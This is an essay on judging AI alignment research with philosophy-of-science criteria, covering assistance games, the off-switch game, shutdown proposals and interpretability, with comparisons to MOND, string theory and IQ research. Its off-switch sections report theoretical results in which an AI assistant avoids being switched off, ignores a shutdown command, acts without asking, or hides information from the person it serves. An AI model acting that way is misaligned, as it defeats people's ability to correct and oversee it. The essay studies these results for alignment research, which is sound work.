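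A historical objection is harder to answer. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Justus von Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Antoine Lavoisier's, which had only one. Lavoisier's problem was that his theory couldn't explain why compounds such as hydrogen chloride are acids. Defenders of Laudan could say that this problem outweighed Liebig's three. Perhaps it did, but if they choose the weights after learning what the chemists decided, the method doesn't explain the decision.

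Koertge also doubted that anyone could count solved problems, because every theory has infinitely many consequences. Laudan replied that he counted only states of affairs that someone has already observed, and their number is finite. But he conceded that his method still needed "unambiguous criteria for individuating problems and for weighting their relative importance", and called it a sketch of a model. He thought it might help to use Bayesian methods, which represent strength of belief as probabilities, but feared they would raise more questions than they answered.

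### When machines write the proofs

Counting theorems has become a much worse way to avoid these difficulties now that AI systems write proofs in bulk, as OpenAI's release of October 2026 illustrates. A theorem is definite, and a computer can often check it, but someone could ask such a system to prove the utility indifference result again for two buttons, for a button that sometimes fails, for an agent that discounts future rewards, and so on. Every version might be correct and new. The research tradition with the most computing power would then have the most theorems, and a funder couldn't tell from the count which tradition was closer to a safe shutdown.

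Laudan's finite count doesn't help much here, because it stayed small only while examining each consequence took effort, and machines now do much of that work. A better rule is to count only problems posed before the proof existed, and to count all theorems that answer the same requirement under the same assumptions as one. A hundred variations on the bonus argument would then count once, unless one of them removed an assumption that had limited the proposal.

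Automated proof may help more with the problems a programme creates than with those it solves. Computer checking can catch the kind of mistake that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct in their work on debate, so internal contradictions should become rarer. A system that can write proofs could also look for counterexamples, such as an environment in which an agent that satisfies a proposal's definitions still cuts the wire to its button. Few researchers enjoy attacking their own formalism, and the funder might gain more from a month of this search than from another hundred theorems.

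### Which proposal to trust and which to fund

None of these proposals deserves acceptance in the sense a company would need. All the results except the gridworld experiments depend on an agent that pursues exactly the goals its designers wrote down, and developers don't know how to guarantee that in a trained system. The five ranked goals may well have the highest score on the original list, but that depends on how much a reviewer marks them down for assuming that someone can measure truthfulness.

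Thornley's tradition probably has the best case for pursuit. In two years it went from a theorem about why ordinary agents interfere with the shutdown button to trained agents that show no preference for staying on. Its main weakness is easy to measure by counting the coins that the agents fail to collect. The indifference tradition has been slower. The two most recent proposals are too new to have a rate of progress.

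The margin is small. A funder who weights the successor requirement several times as heavily as the others has good grounds to reverse the order and back the work on ranked goals, because an agent that collects coins on a small board has no opportunity to build a successor.

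## Kuhn's criteria and the test of fruitfulness

Laudan's method left the funder to decide how much each problem should count. This would not have surprised Kuhn, who thought that competent scientists share a set of standards but apply them differently and reach different conclusions, and that science benefits from these differences.

Critics had accused him of making the choice between theories "a matter of mob psychology". In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn replied that scientists do have good reasons for their choices, and he listed five features of a good theory:

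- *Accuracy*: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations in its own domain.
- *Consistency*: it contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related matters.
- *Scope*: its consequences reach well beyond the facts it was designed to explain.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it reveals new phenomena, or relationships nobody had noticed between known ones.

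Kuhn did not think the list was complete. He called fruitfulness less standard than the others but especially important to scientists' actual decisions.

### Shared values, different verdicts

The criteria are imprecise. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's, so by that measure neither was simpler. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two, and this was the kind of simplicity that mattered to Kepler and Galileo.

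The criteria also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required the earth to stand still. Accuracy favoured neither side until Kepler revised Copernicus's system, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, so Kepler must have had some reason other than accuracy to work on it.

Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favour different theories in different respects. In the eighteenth century some chemists explained burning by oxygen and others by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, while the phlogiston theory accounted for the fact that metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn thought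 they could disagree about this without breaking any rule.

Kuhn therefore treated the criteria as values that influence a choice, not as rules that settle it. He also thought the disagreement was useful, because a new theory usually looks weak at first. If all scientists followed one rule, they would either abandon good theories too early or never develop new ones. A funder could take this as a reason to split her budget between programmes that reasonable judges rank differently, though it doesn't help her decide which judges are reasonable.

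### What fruitfulness is

Kuhn's definition of fruitfulness sounds a lot like scope. In *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, Nolan (1999) asked whether fruitfulness adds anything to the other virtues. People often call a theory fruitful because it raises many new problems, but Nolan pointed out that facing many problems is an odd thing to praise in a theory. Kuhn thought scientists like such a theory because it gives them something to work on. Nolan replied that they may also like a theory because it attracts research funding, and neither preference is a reason to think the theory is good.

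In alignment, a formalism that yields a steady supply of publishable theorems will attract doctoral students whether or not it helps anyone build a safe system.

Nolan proposed a better definition, in which a theory is fertile to the extent that modified versions of it can explain new phenomena, resolve anomalies or unify things that seemed separate. John Dalton's atomic theory of gases was very fertile in this sense, though physicists have since changed nearly all its details.

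The philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished *proven* fertility, a theory's record of successful development, from *untested* fertility, its promise. Nolan later compared untested fertility to a lottery ticket, which has value only because it offers a chance of something valuable, in this case a later theory that is more accurate or has wider scope.

Proven fertility is harder to justify as a virtue. If one theory has reached its third version after two successful revisions, and a newly invented rival fits the evidence equally well, it isn't obvious why the history should matter. Nolan answers that all three versions share a general idea, such as that gases are made of atoms, and that this idea had already been proposed when the new evidence came in. The evidence therefore supports the idea in the way that a novel prediction does. Anyone who gives no extra credit for novel predictions has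 no reason to value the history either.

Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, objects that the general idea is too vague to have predicted the new evidence, so it deserves no credit for predicting it. He adds that Nolan ignores the reason McMullin gave. Theorists begin with simplifications they know to be false. Newton first treated the sun as infinitely massive and the planets as points. He later let the sun and planets circle a common centre and treated the planets as balls. McMullin called a theory fertile when dropping such simplifications removes its anomalies, because the repair then comes from the theory itself. He also took this as a sign that the theory had got something right about the world. Schindler accepts that such repairs are better than makeshift ones, but he finds that McMullin's favourite example, the development of Bohr's model of the atom, doesn't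 support the further claim about truth.

A funder can use McMullin's idea without accepting that claim, by checking what happened when researchers removed a formalism's original simplifications.

In *Fruitfulness* (2024), Chris Haufe asks how scientists can have good reason to take up a new approach when only the old one has a record of success. As Schindler and Duerr (2025) explain in *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness*, he answers that a promising approach sets problems up in a way that makes them solvable. For example, Newton's mechanics covers any conic-section orbit, not only the ellipses that planets follow, so solving one orbit makes a whole family of problems look solvable. Haufe defines fruitfulness as "the unexpected production of multiple families of solvable problems".

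Schindler and Duerr complain that Haufe barely explains what makes a problem solvable. They also think he underrates early successes, which give some reason to expect more. Kuehn (2026), in *Chris Haufe. Fruitfulness*, is more sympathetic, but thinks the argument works better if scientists value solvable problems for the solutions they will eventually yield. Haufe largely lets practitioners decide which problems resemble one another. That is risky in a small field, where the practitioners may all belong to the programme under review, so a funder would want to see that someone outside the programme had solved some of the problems.

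### Carnap's requirements on a definition

Kuhn and Nolan wrote about theories, but many formalisms centre on a definition. Carnap discussed how to judge definitions in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one *explication*. According to *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015), he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple.

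*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) illustrates this with Carnap's example of fish. The everyday concept is fine for a fishmonger, but biologists replaced it with a narrower one, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, which excludes whales. The new concept is similar enough to replace the old one in most cases that matter. It is also more fruitful, which for Carnap meant that one can state a greater number of general laws with it. Simplicity only decides between definitions that meet the other requirements equally well.

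Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that exactness matters less than it seems to, because it is valuable only when it is fruitful. They also find a tension between similarity and fruitfulness. A definition that matched the informal idea perfectly would add little to what people already knew. The further a definition departs from the idea, the more people can learn from it, but the less sure they can be that it is still about the same thing.

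Departing from the everyday concept did very little harm in biology but could do a great deal in alignment, because a machine built to satisfy an exact definition of "helpful" would also have whatever faults the definition failed to rule out.

### Four questions to ask of a formalism

A reviewer can put these analyses to work by asking four questions.

1. Did the formalism yield results that its authors did not build in?
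2. Did its main results survive when someone changed the assumptions?
3. Did it raise problems that other people could solve?
4. Did it lead to better formalisms?

Counting the papers whose results depend on a formalism's definitions is more informative about its fruitfulness than counting citations. Researchers may cite a paper only because papers in the field usually mention it in the introduction, or because they think it is wrong.

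The fourth question comes from *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short post by Raemon, who helps run the online forum LessWrong. Raemon recalls asking John Wentworth whether a good paradigm for alignment was "natural abstraction", the hypothesis that different minds learning about the same world will settle on much the same concepts. Wentworth said it wasn't, but that it was likely to produce one closer to the right paradigm, which he guessed was about three paradigms away. Raemon concluded that researchers should ask whether a line of work will lead to better ones, as well as whether it is making progress now.

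He admits that people may not be able to answer this accurately. One commenter suggested asking instead whether the work's value depends on its researchers being right about many things or comes largely from their finding out where they are wrong. That question is easier to answer from experience.

### Assistance games: learning what someone wants

Nobody seems to have put these questions to assistance games, so the answers below are reconstructions.

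Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues called their 2016 model *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from her behaviour. The model is a game between a person $H$ and a robot $R$, given by

$$M = \langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle.$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the world, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward $R$ depends on the state, both actions and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants and belongs to the set $\Theta$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows $\theta$.

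Earlier methods usually assumed that the person behaves as an expert would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this is often not her best choice. In their example, a person wants paperclips, each worth $\theta$, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

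Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 but teaches the robot something that raises the value of its output by about 4.

The definition doesn't mention teaching. Teaching follows from a shared goal that only one side knows, so the formalism does well on the question of whether it yields results that nobody built in. It also gave other researchers a problem to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown how to turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent, but the calculation grew exponentially with the number of possible values of $\theta$. In 2018 Dhruv Malik, Malayandi Palaniappan and colleagues removed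 that exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger games they could now solve, the people still taught and the robots still learned from it.

### The off-switch game

The best-known result comes from a smaller model, published in 2017. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always chooses correctly, asking her is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ on average, and

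$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the most the robot can get without asking. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better, so it has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 6 on average, while asking first is worth 8 because the person stops the robot whenever the action would do harm.

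The robot's reason to defer weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $G$ be the average gain from the action, counting harmful cases as zero, and $L$ the average loss, counting beneficial cases as zero. The robot does better by acting without asking when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

In the example $G = 8$ and $L = 2$, so the robot should stop asking if she is wrong more than a fifth of the time. If it were 99% sure the action was good, it should stop once she was wrong more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking, even if the person never makes mistakes.

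The inequality is unsurprising, because it is a version of an old theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. The contribution was to recognise that the theorem applies to an off switch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the incentive disappears when people most need it, because a sufficiently capable machine will eventually have learned all it can about what people want and will then have no reason to ask. That does no harm if the machine has learned correctly. But in 2018 Ryan Carey showed that if programmers make a mistake in specifying the possible values of $\theta$, the machine can become confident of something false and ignore a command to shut down. The guarantee depends on the programmers including the true value among the possibilities, which is almost as hard as telling the machine what people want.

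### When the person cannot see everything

The original games also assume that the person and the robot both see the whole state of the world. Two papers from late 2024 dropped this assumption.

In the partially observable off-switch game, by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues, each side has information that the other lacks. They proved that the best possible assistant to a perfectly rational person may sometimes avoid being switched off. A small example shows how. An assistant can install an update on a person's computer. It knows which version of a program she has, and she knows which of two jobs she needs it for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the update is worth:

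| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Version 2 | 3 | −5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the version from the question. She allows the update for job A, where it is worth 1 on average, and refuses it for job B, where it is worth −1. Over all four cases the pair average 0.5. They do better if the assistant installs the update without asking when it sees version 1, and asks only when it sees version 2. She then knows that a question means version 2, so she allows the update for job A and refuses it for job B, and the average rises to 1.25. No other strategy does better. But in one case out of four the assistant installs an update that she would have refused if she had known the version.

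If the assistant and the human could tell each other everything, the assistant could safely defer every time. But Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the best assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a good assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person sees, even when she plays as well as possible and a similar action would leave her view alone. If she looks only at the immediate results of her choices, the assistant may hide information to learn her preferences from how she chooses without it. That incentive goes away if she can tell the assistant what she wants.

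Deference therefore does not hold up when its assumptions change. It held for a person who makes no mistakes and sees everything, but it fails when either condition is removed. McMullin holds that removing a simplification from a good theory resolves its anomalies, whereas here it produced new ones.

Carnap's requirement of similarity also applies to these results, because most people wouldn't call an assistant helpful if it hid things from the person it serves. The definition seems to leave out part of the informal idea, namely that a good assistant is honest even when a little concealment would be useful. If so, a designer would have to add honesty as a separate requirement, as the proposal with five ranked goals does for shutdown. It is also possible, though less likely, that we have learned something unexpected about helping from the definition, as people learned from the biologists'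 definition that whales aren't fish.

### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley presented AssistanceZero, which works in a much larger world. It builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. AssistanceZero adds a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and how much each action will be worth to her, so the assistant can plan while still unsure of her goal.

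AssistanceZero was tested in a version of the building game Minecraft, where a person wants to build a particular house and the assistant has to help without being told which one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. AssistanceZero did better than both standard reinforcement learning methods that don't plan ahead and an assistant trained to imitate people. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a house.

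This answers the common complaint that nobody could ever compute a solution to an assistance game of realistic size. But a house made of blocks is an unusually clear goal. The player knows what she wants, and nothing the assistant does changes her mind. The experiment also tests helpfulness rather than deference, so it offers no evidence on whether a trained assistant would leave an off switch alone or keep the person properly informed.

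### How fruitful are assistance games?

The record of proven fertility is good. A short definition led to results about teaching, shutdown and concealment, and then to a working assistant. Researchers outside the Berkeley group also contributed, including Carey and, in 2017, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, mostly at the Australian National University. Wängberg and colleagues reworked the off-switch game so that one can calculate the robot's best action for any belief it might have and any pattern of human error. The partially observable version also improves on the original formalism, because a person can't be expected to see everything that a capable assistant does.

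This fruitfulness is odd, however, because many of the best results count against the original hope that a machine unsure of our wishes would defer to us. The work does well on the commenter's variant of Raemon's question, since researchers have learned a lot from finding where the first model was wrong. Russell co-authored both 2024 papers, which suggests that the programme's own members are willing to look for its faults.

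Kuhn's other criteria require a rival, and the obvious one is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the method that companies have used to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. This method is ahead on accuracy in the plainest sense, because it has worked on language models at a large scale. Assistance games have wider scope. In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out that an agent in such a game can act while it is still learning, put off decisions that it would regret if it had misunderstood, and ask a question only when the answer would change what it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can't do any of this in its simplest form, because the learning is finished before the model acts.

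As with Copernicus and Ptolemy, which of the two is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. The assistance game is simpler to state, since one model covers teaching, asking and deferring, but its rival is far simpler to compute. A company choosing a training method for next year has good reason to care more about ease of computation, while a funder of theory could reasonably give more weight to scope.

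On fruitfulness alone, assistance games deserve pursuit but not acceptance. The case for them would become much stronger if a language model trained this way asked for help or accepted correction when a conventionally trained model of equal ability did not. It would become weaker if the next few years produced only more examples of perverse assistants and no condition, plausible for real people, under which deference returns.

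### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Kuhn trusted verdicts like this one to the collective judgement of a community whose members had the same training, not to individuals working alone. It isn't clear that alignment has such a community. Researchers often describe the field as *pre-paradigmatic*, like the study of electricity before Franklin. A logician at a nonprofit and an engineer at an AI company, for example, may not agree on which problems the field should solve.

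Some conclude that the field most urgently needs a paradigm. Others worry that settling on one too early would lock in bad assumptions, when choosing the right starting point may be at least half of the work.

Some alignment researchers think the field relies far too much on Kuhn. They point out that his account rests mostly on his own case studies, and that people often mean different things by "pre-paradigmatic". They also argue that physicists want to understand something, whereas alignment researchers want to make a capable AI that is good for people. On this view, alignment researchers largely agree about the goal and disagree only about how to reach it. They add that theories of AI agents will probably look more like biology than physics, with most of the work coming after people understand the general picture.

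Engineers don't have to choose a single paradigm. Car designers and train designers use the same physics to build different machines, and nobody needs to decide which group is right. Debate, ranked goals and assistance games could all end up as parts of one system, so a funder need not treat them as rivals.

The claim that researchers agree about the goal is less convincing. Many want to understand minds first and build afterwards, while others would settle for getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully understands. Both groups want a good outcome, but they would disagree about whether AssistanceZero counts as progress. The replies to Raemon's post split the same way. One commenter judges work by whether it brings us closer to understanding what is happening in minds. Another thinks that groups can rarely agree about that, but can easily agree that something now works that didn't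 before.

If the second commenter is right, a field without shared training should give most weight to problems that outsiders can recognise as solved. That would favour AssistanceZero over the theorems on concealment, although the theorems may be more important for safety. Kuhn's criteria can't settle which should count for more, because they only work in a community that already knows roughly how to use them. They can still show where two reviewers disagree. If one backs assistance games for their scope and the other rejects them because they have barely been tried on language models, each knows what evidence would change the other's mind.

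### Explanatory virtues in interpretability

The closest published attempt to use Kuhn's criteria in AI safety concerns *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies the internal parts of neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Kuhn's ideas fit this area better than they fit most of alignment, because its researchers have real objects to examine and their explanations can turn out to be false.

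In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that the field has many methods for producing explanations but no agreed way to tell which ones are good. They draw explanatory virtues from four sources. The first is Kuhn. The second is Bayesian reasoning, which favours explanations that make the evidence probable and are plausible before the evidence is considered. The third is the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing any detail would spoil it. The fourth is the philosophical tradition that explains events by general laws.

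When they compared existing methods against this list, they judged *compact proofs* especially promising. A researcher using this method proves that a network will get at least a certain share of answers right. She could prove this by checking every possible input, but that would take an enormous amount of time. If she understands how the network works, she can write a much shorter proof. The length of the proof measures how simple her explanation of the network is, and the gap between the proved and the actual performance measures how much the explanation misses.

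This turns two of Kuhn's criteria, simplicity and accuracy, into numbers that different judges would calculate in the same way, which none of the procedures applied to assistance games, debate or shutdown has done. It works because the explanation concerns one particular network whose performance anyone can measure. A definition of deference has no such object to be checked against. A proof's length also doesn't indicate what the next researcher will be able to do with the proof.

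## Do such verdicts agree, and do they last?

Two reviewers who write compact proofs about the same network should calculate the same score. None of the other appraisals has had a second reviewer so far, and all are too recent to know whether they will last. In other sciences, people have applied the same tests for decades, sometimes reaching opposite verdicts on the same programme.

### Modified gravity and dark matter

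Stars in the outer parts of spiral galaxies move faster than Newton's laws predict from the visible matter alone. Most cosmologists conclude that galaxies also contain dark matter, an unknown substance that would make up about 85% of all matter and that no experiment has directly detected. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom instead proposed changing the law of gravity, in a theory called modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND).

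MOND departs from Newton only where gravity is extremely weak, below an acceleration $a_0$ of about one eighty-billionth of gravity at the earth's surface. Far below that value, a star that Newton would give the acceleration $a_N$ accelerates at $\sqrt{a_N a_0}$. For a star circling a mass $M$ at speed $v$ and distance $r$,

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \sqrt{\frac{GM}{r^2}\,a_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^4 = G M a_0.$$

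Distance has dropped out of the formula, so all the outer stars move at the same speed, as astronomers observe. The formula also implies that a galaxy whose outer stars move twice as fast as another's has sixteen times the mass. If visible matter is all there is, every bump in a galaxy's brightness should come with a bump in the speeds of its stars. Astronomers find these matching bumps, which is surprising if most of the mass is invisible.

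The best-known favourable appraisal of MOND is a book by the astrophysicist David Merritt, which assesses it by the philosophers' criteria. His *Evaluating an Alternative Cosmology* (2021) summarises the book's verdict that MOND has repeatedly made successful new predictions, while the standard cosmological model has rarely if ever done so since cosmologists added dark matter to it around 1980. *MOND and Methodology* (Merritt, 2022) adds that cosmologists have almost always adjusted the standard model after the observations were made, often to fit facts that MOND researchers had predicted.

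The philosophers Patrick Duerr and William Wolf disagree with MOND's advocates. In *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, they used ideas from Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan to examine MOND and its successors, and found that none of the four supports a favourable verdict. They think the advocates have often misread these philosophers. On their reading of Popper, experiments have already refuted most versions of the theory.

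Both sides accept most of the same facts. Duerr and Wolf concede that MOND predicts the behaviour of individual galaxies better than the standard model does. They disagree with Merritt partly about what belongs to the programme. Milgrom's 1983 formula covers galaxies, but a rival to the standard model has to cover the whole universe, so researchers had to extend MOND into theories that could replace Einstein's. Observations have ruled out several of these extensions. A reviewer who appraises only the original formula sees a string of successes, but the record looks more mixed if every extension counts as a revision of the same programme.

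They could also disagree about which facts are new. Milgrom built MOND to give the outer stars a constant speed, so that fact isn't new by anyone's definition. The relation between mass and speed is harder to classify. Astronomers had reported a similar relation in 1977, using brightness instead of mass, so it wasn't new by Lakatos's first definition. Whether it was new by Zahar's depends on how much Milgrom relied on it when he chose his formula. The matching bumps in brightness and speed are better candidates for new facts.

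Merritt and his critics also use the standard model in different ways. Popper held that evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is improbable given everything else we accept. His example was the astronomer James Challis, who saw Neptune near its predicted position before anyone else but took no notice, because an unknown star of that brightness was quite likely to be there. By this rule, MOND's successes are impressive because the accepted theory gave no reason to expect them. Duerr and Wolf instead use accepted theory to argue against MOND. They call a theory *ad hoc* if it fits badly with what we already have good reason to believe, and they find MOND more ad hoc than dark matter. MOND's conflict with accepted theory therefore makes its successes count for more in Merritt's appraisal and makes the theory less credible in Duerr and Wolf's. Neither use is a mistake, and none of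 the philosophers explained how to balance them.

### String theory

String theory is an attempt to describe gravity and the other forces in a single theory, in which every particle is a vibration of a tiny string. It has dominated fundamental physics for decades without producing a new, testable prediction.

Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology*, reconstructed string theory as a Lakatosian programme. Its hard core includes the claims that the basic objects are extended rather than pointlike and that quantum mechanics is correct. Its protective belt includes the claim that the extra dimensions the theory needs are too small to observe. String theorists once hoped to calculate the constants of nature, such as the strengths of the forces, but found a huge number of possible combinations. Some then proposed that each combination has its own universe, perhaps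 $10^{500}$ in all, and that we live in one that allows life. Johansson and Matsubara regard this as typical of a degenerating programme, because theorists changed the theory to fit known facts and predicted nothing new.

They don't hold to that verdict throughout the paper. Elsewhere they write that Lakatos's test can't separate string theory from its competitors, because nobody has tested any of them. They also admit they are tempted to call string theory theoretically but not empirically progressive. Branahl's label of stagnation might fit better than any of these verdicts, since the relevant experiments are far beyond present technology.

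Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg had already appraised string theory in 2007. According to Johansson and Matsubara, Cartwright and Frigg replaced Lakatos's single test with a list that included successful novel predictions, new technologies, consistency, elegance, explanatory and unifying power, and truth. They found progress in explanation and unification, but not enough to call the programme progressive overall. Johansson and Matsubara object that elegance is a matter of taste, and that truth is the aim of research and can't be a criterion for judging it.

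String theory's strongest claim to a novel success depends on when the programme began. Around 1970 it was a theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and its equations contained an unwanted particle that physicists later recognised as a possible carrier of gravity. If the programme includes those early years, the connection with gravity was unplanned and counts as novel under Zahar's definition. If it began when physicists adopted string theory as a theory of gravity, they were already looking for that connection. Even in the first case the success counts for less by Lakatos's standard, because he wanted predictions that rival theories do not make, and Einstein's theory already describes gravity.

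The verdict also depends on the choice of rival. String theory's main competitor, loop quantum gravity, is a theory of gravity alone. It looks like a failure to a reviewer who wants one theory of all the forces, but like an equal to one who wants only a quantum theory of gravity.

Although they label string theory differently, both pairs conclude that physicists should continue to work on it. Cartwright and Frigg cite Lakatos's advice to treat young programmes leniently. Johansson and Matsubara note that Lakatos told scientists to leave a degenerating programme for a progressive one, and that string theorists have no progressive one to join. But Johansson and Matsubara see no good reason for most of the effort to go into string theory. The agreement is encouraging for a funder, who needs a decision more than a label, but it means little, since Johansson and Matsubara also found that neither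 Popper nor Kuhn would have told string theorists to stop.

### Advocates as judges

De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) observe that most cosmologists are sceptical of MOND, yet most philosophical analyses of the dispute defend it or stay neutral. The defenders they list include Milgrom, who proposed MOND. Scientists in the majority have little reason to write a philosophical defence of a theory their colleagues already accept, so the published appraisals are not a fair sample of informed opinion.

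Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, they call this approach *neuroconnectionism* and judge it "highly progressive". The approach has produced some novel predictions. In one study, scientists used a network trained to recognise objects to work out which features of an image should matter to the brain, then found that cells in a part of the monkey visual system that nobody had been able to characterise responded to those features. Other groups used networks to design images that made particular neurons fire more strongly than any natural image did.

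They treat failures more generously. Small changes to an image that people would ignore easily fool networks, and networks generalise poorly to unfamiliar cases. Doerig and colleagues call these failures "signposts, not roadblocks" because they suggest how to improve the models. This is reasonable as long as the improvements work, and some have. For example, adding feedback connections made networks match the timing of brain activity better. But Doerig and colleagues also report a finding that a critic would list as an anomaly. In recent vision networks, better performance on the task no longer brings a closer match to the brain, and by one measure the match has been getting worse.

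The hard core is also difficult to attack. Doerig and colleagues define it as the claim that we can best understand the brain's computations by modelling them in artificial neural networks, and add that the programme can have no rigid definition. When critics object that brains manipulate symbols and networks don't, Doerig and colleagues reply that a network can in principle implement any system of symbols. If so, a success for the critics' theory would also be a success for neuroconnectionism. Debate has the same problem if it is read so broadly that any way of questioning an AI counts as part of the programme.

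These examples are too few to show how often advocates find their own side progressive, but they do show how much Lakatos's test leaves to the advocate, who usually chooses the programme's boundary, the list of novel facts and the rival. One useful remedy is a rule of Popper's, listed by Merritt, that anyone who criticises a rival theory should seriously try to apply the same criticism to their own. A funder could ask each applicant to do this in writing, and ask a supporter of the rival programme to list the anomalies.

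### Three tests with one answer

Getting the same verdict on a programme from different tests might seem better evidence than two people getting the same verdict from one test. A recent paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics offers an example.

Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements on them, made far apart, give strongly correlated results. John Bell proved in the 1960s that such correlations can't exceed a certain limit if three assumptions hold. Two of them together rule out any influence of one measurement on the distant result. The third is that the experimenters' choice of what to measure is unrelated to any hidden properties of the particles. Measured correlations have repeatedly exceeded the limit, so at least one assumption is false. Most physicists give up one of the first two. Supporters of *superdeterminism* give up the third, and hold that events as far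 back as the Big Bang fixed both the hidden properties and the experimenters' choices.

Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, compared the two positions using Lakatos's test, Kuhn's criteria and the philosopher Henk de Regt's more recent view that a good theory lets scientists see its consequences without exact calculation. In Lakatos's terms, each side's hard core is in the other's protective belt. The conventional position came out ahead on all three tests.

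The three results are less independent than they look. Kitajima's main evidence that the conventional position is intelligible is quantum teleportation, a way of transferring the state of one particle to another that physicists proposed in 1993 and demonstrated in 1997. Teleportation is also part of his evidence that the position is fruitful under Kuhn and progressive under Lakatos. The tests agree largely because they all rely on the same success.

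Kitajima doesn't treat the verdict as final. Superdeterminism needs complicated extra machinery, but its supporters can say that a fully determined universe is simpler at a deeper level. Someone who gave most weight to that kind of simplicity could reasonably prefer superdeterminism. He adds that the choice between the three frameworks is partly a matter of judgement.

The comparison was also useful apart from its verdict. Once Kitajima had written down superdeterminism's core, belt and positive heuristic, he could keep the core and replace the heuristic. One can suppose that an eavesdropper partly knows the experimenters' choices, rather than that the Big Bang fixed them, and calculate how much she would have to know to produce the observed correlations. This matters in practice to anyone who uses entangled particles to send secret messages. A reviewer of an alignment programme might likewise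 learn more from writing out its parts than from the verdict.

### The IQ dispute

In 1974 the philosopher Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help and encouragement, applied Lakatos's test to research on why average intelligence test scores differ between groups. One programme attributed the differences mainly to heredity and the other to environment. Urbach judged the environmentalist programme to be degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival.

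In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that IQ scores had risen massively over time in fourteen countries. The higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, so heredity could not explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos, this put the environmentalist programme in the lead, thirteen years after Urbach had judged it to be degenerating. The entry calls the episode an "own goal" for Lakatos's methodology.

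New evidence is a good reason for any verdict to change, so the reversal doesn't show that the test is arbitrary. Flynn's result showed that something other than heredity can produce very large gaps in scores, which is what the environmentalists needed. It didn't settle what causes the differences between groups living at the same time.

The case is more worrying for anyone who would have acted on the verdict. A funder who stopped supporting environmental research in 1975 would have followed the best Lakatosian advice available and backed the wrong side. She would have been better off if the verdict had come with a list of findings that would reverse it. A large change in scores within one population was an obvious candidate, and looking for it would have cost much less than waiting for someone to come across it.

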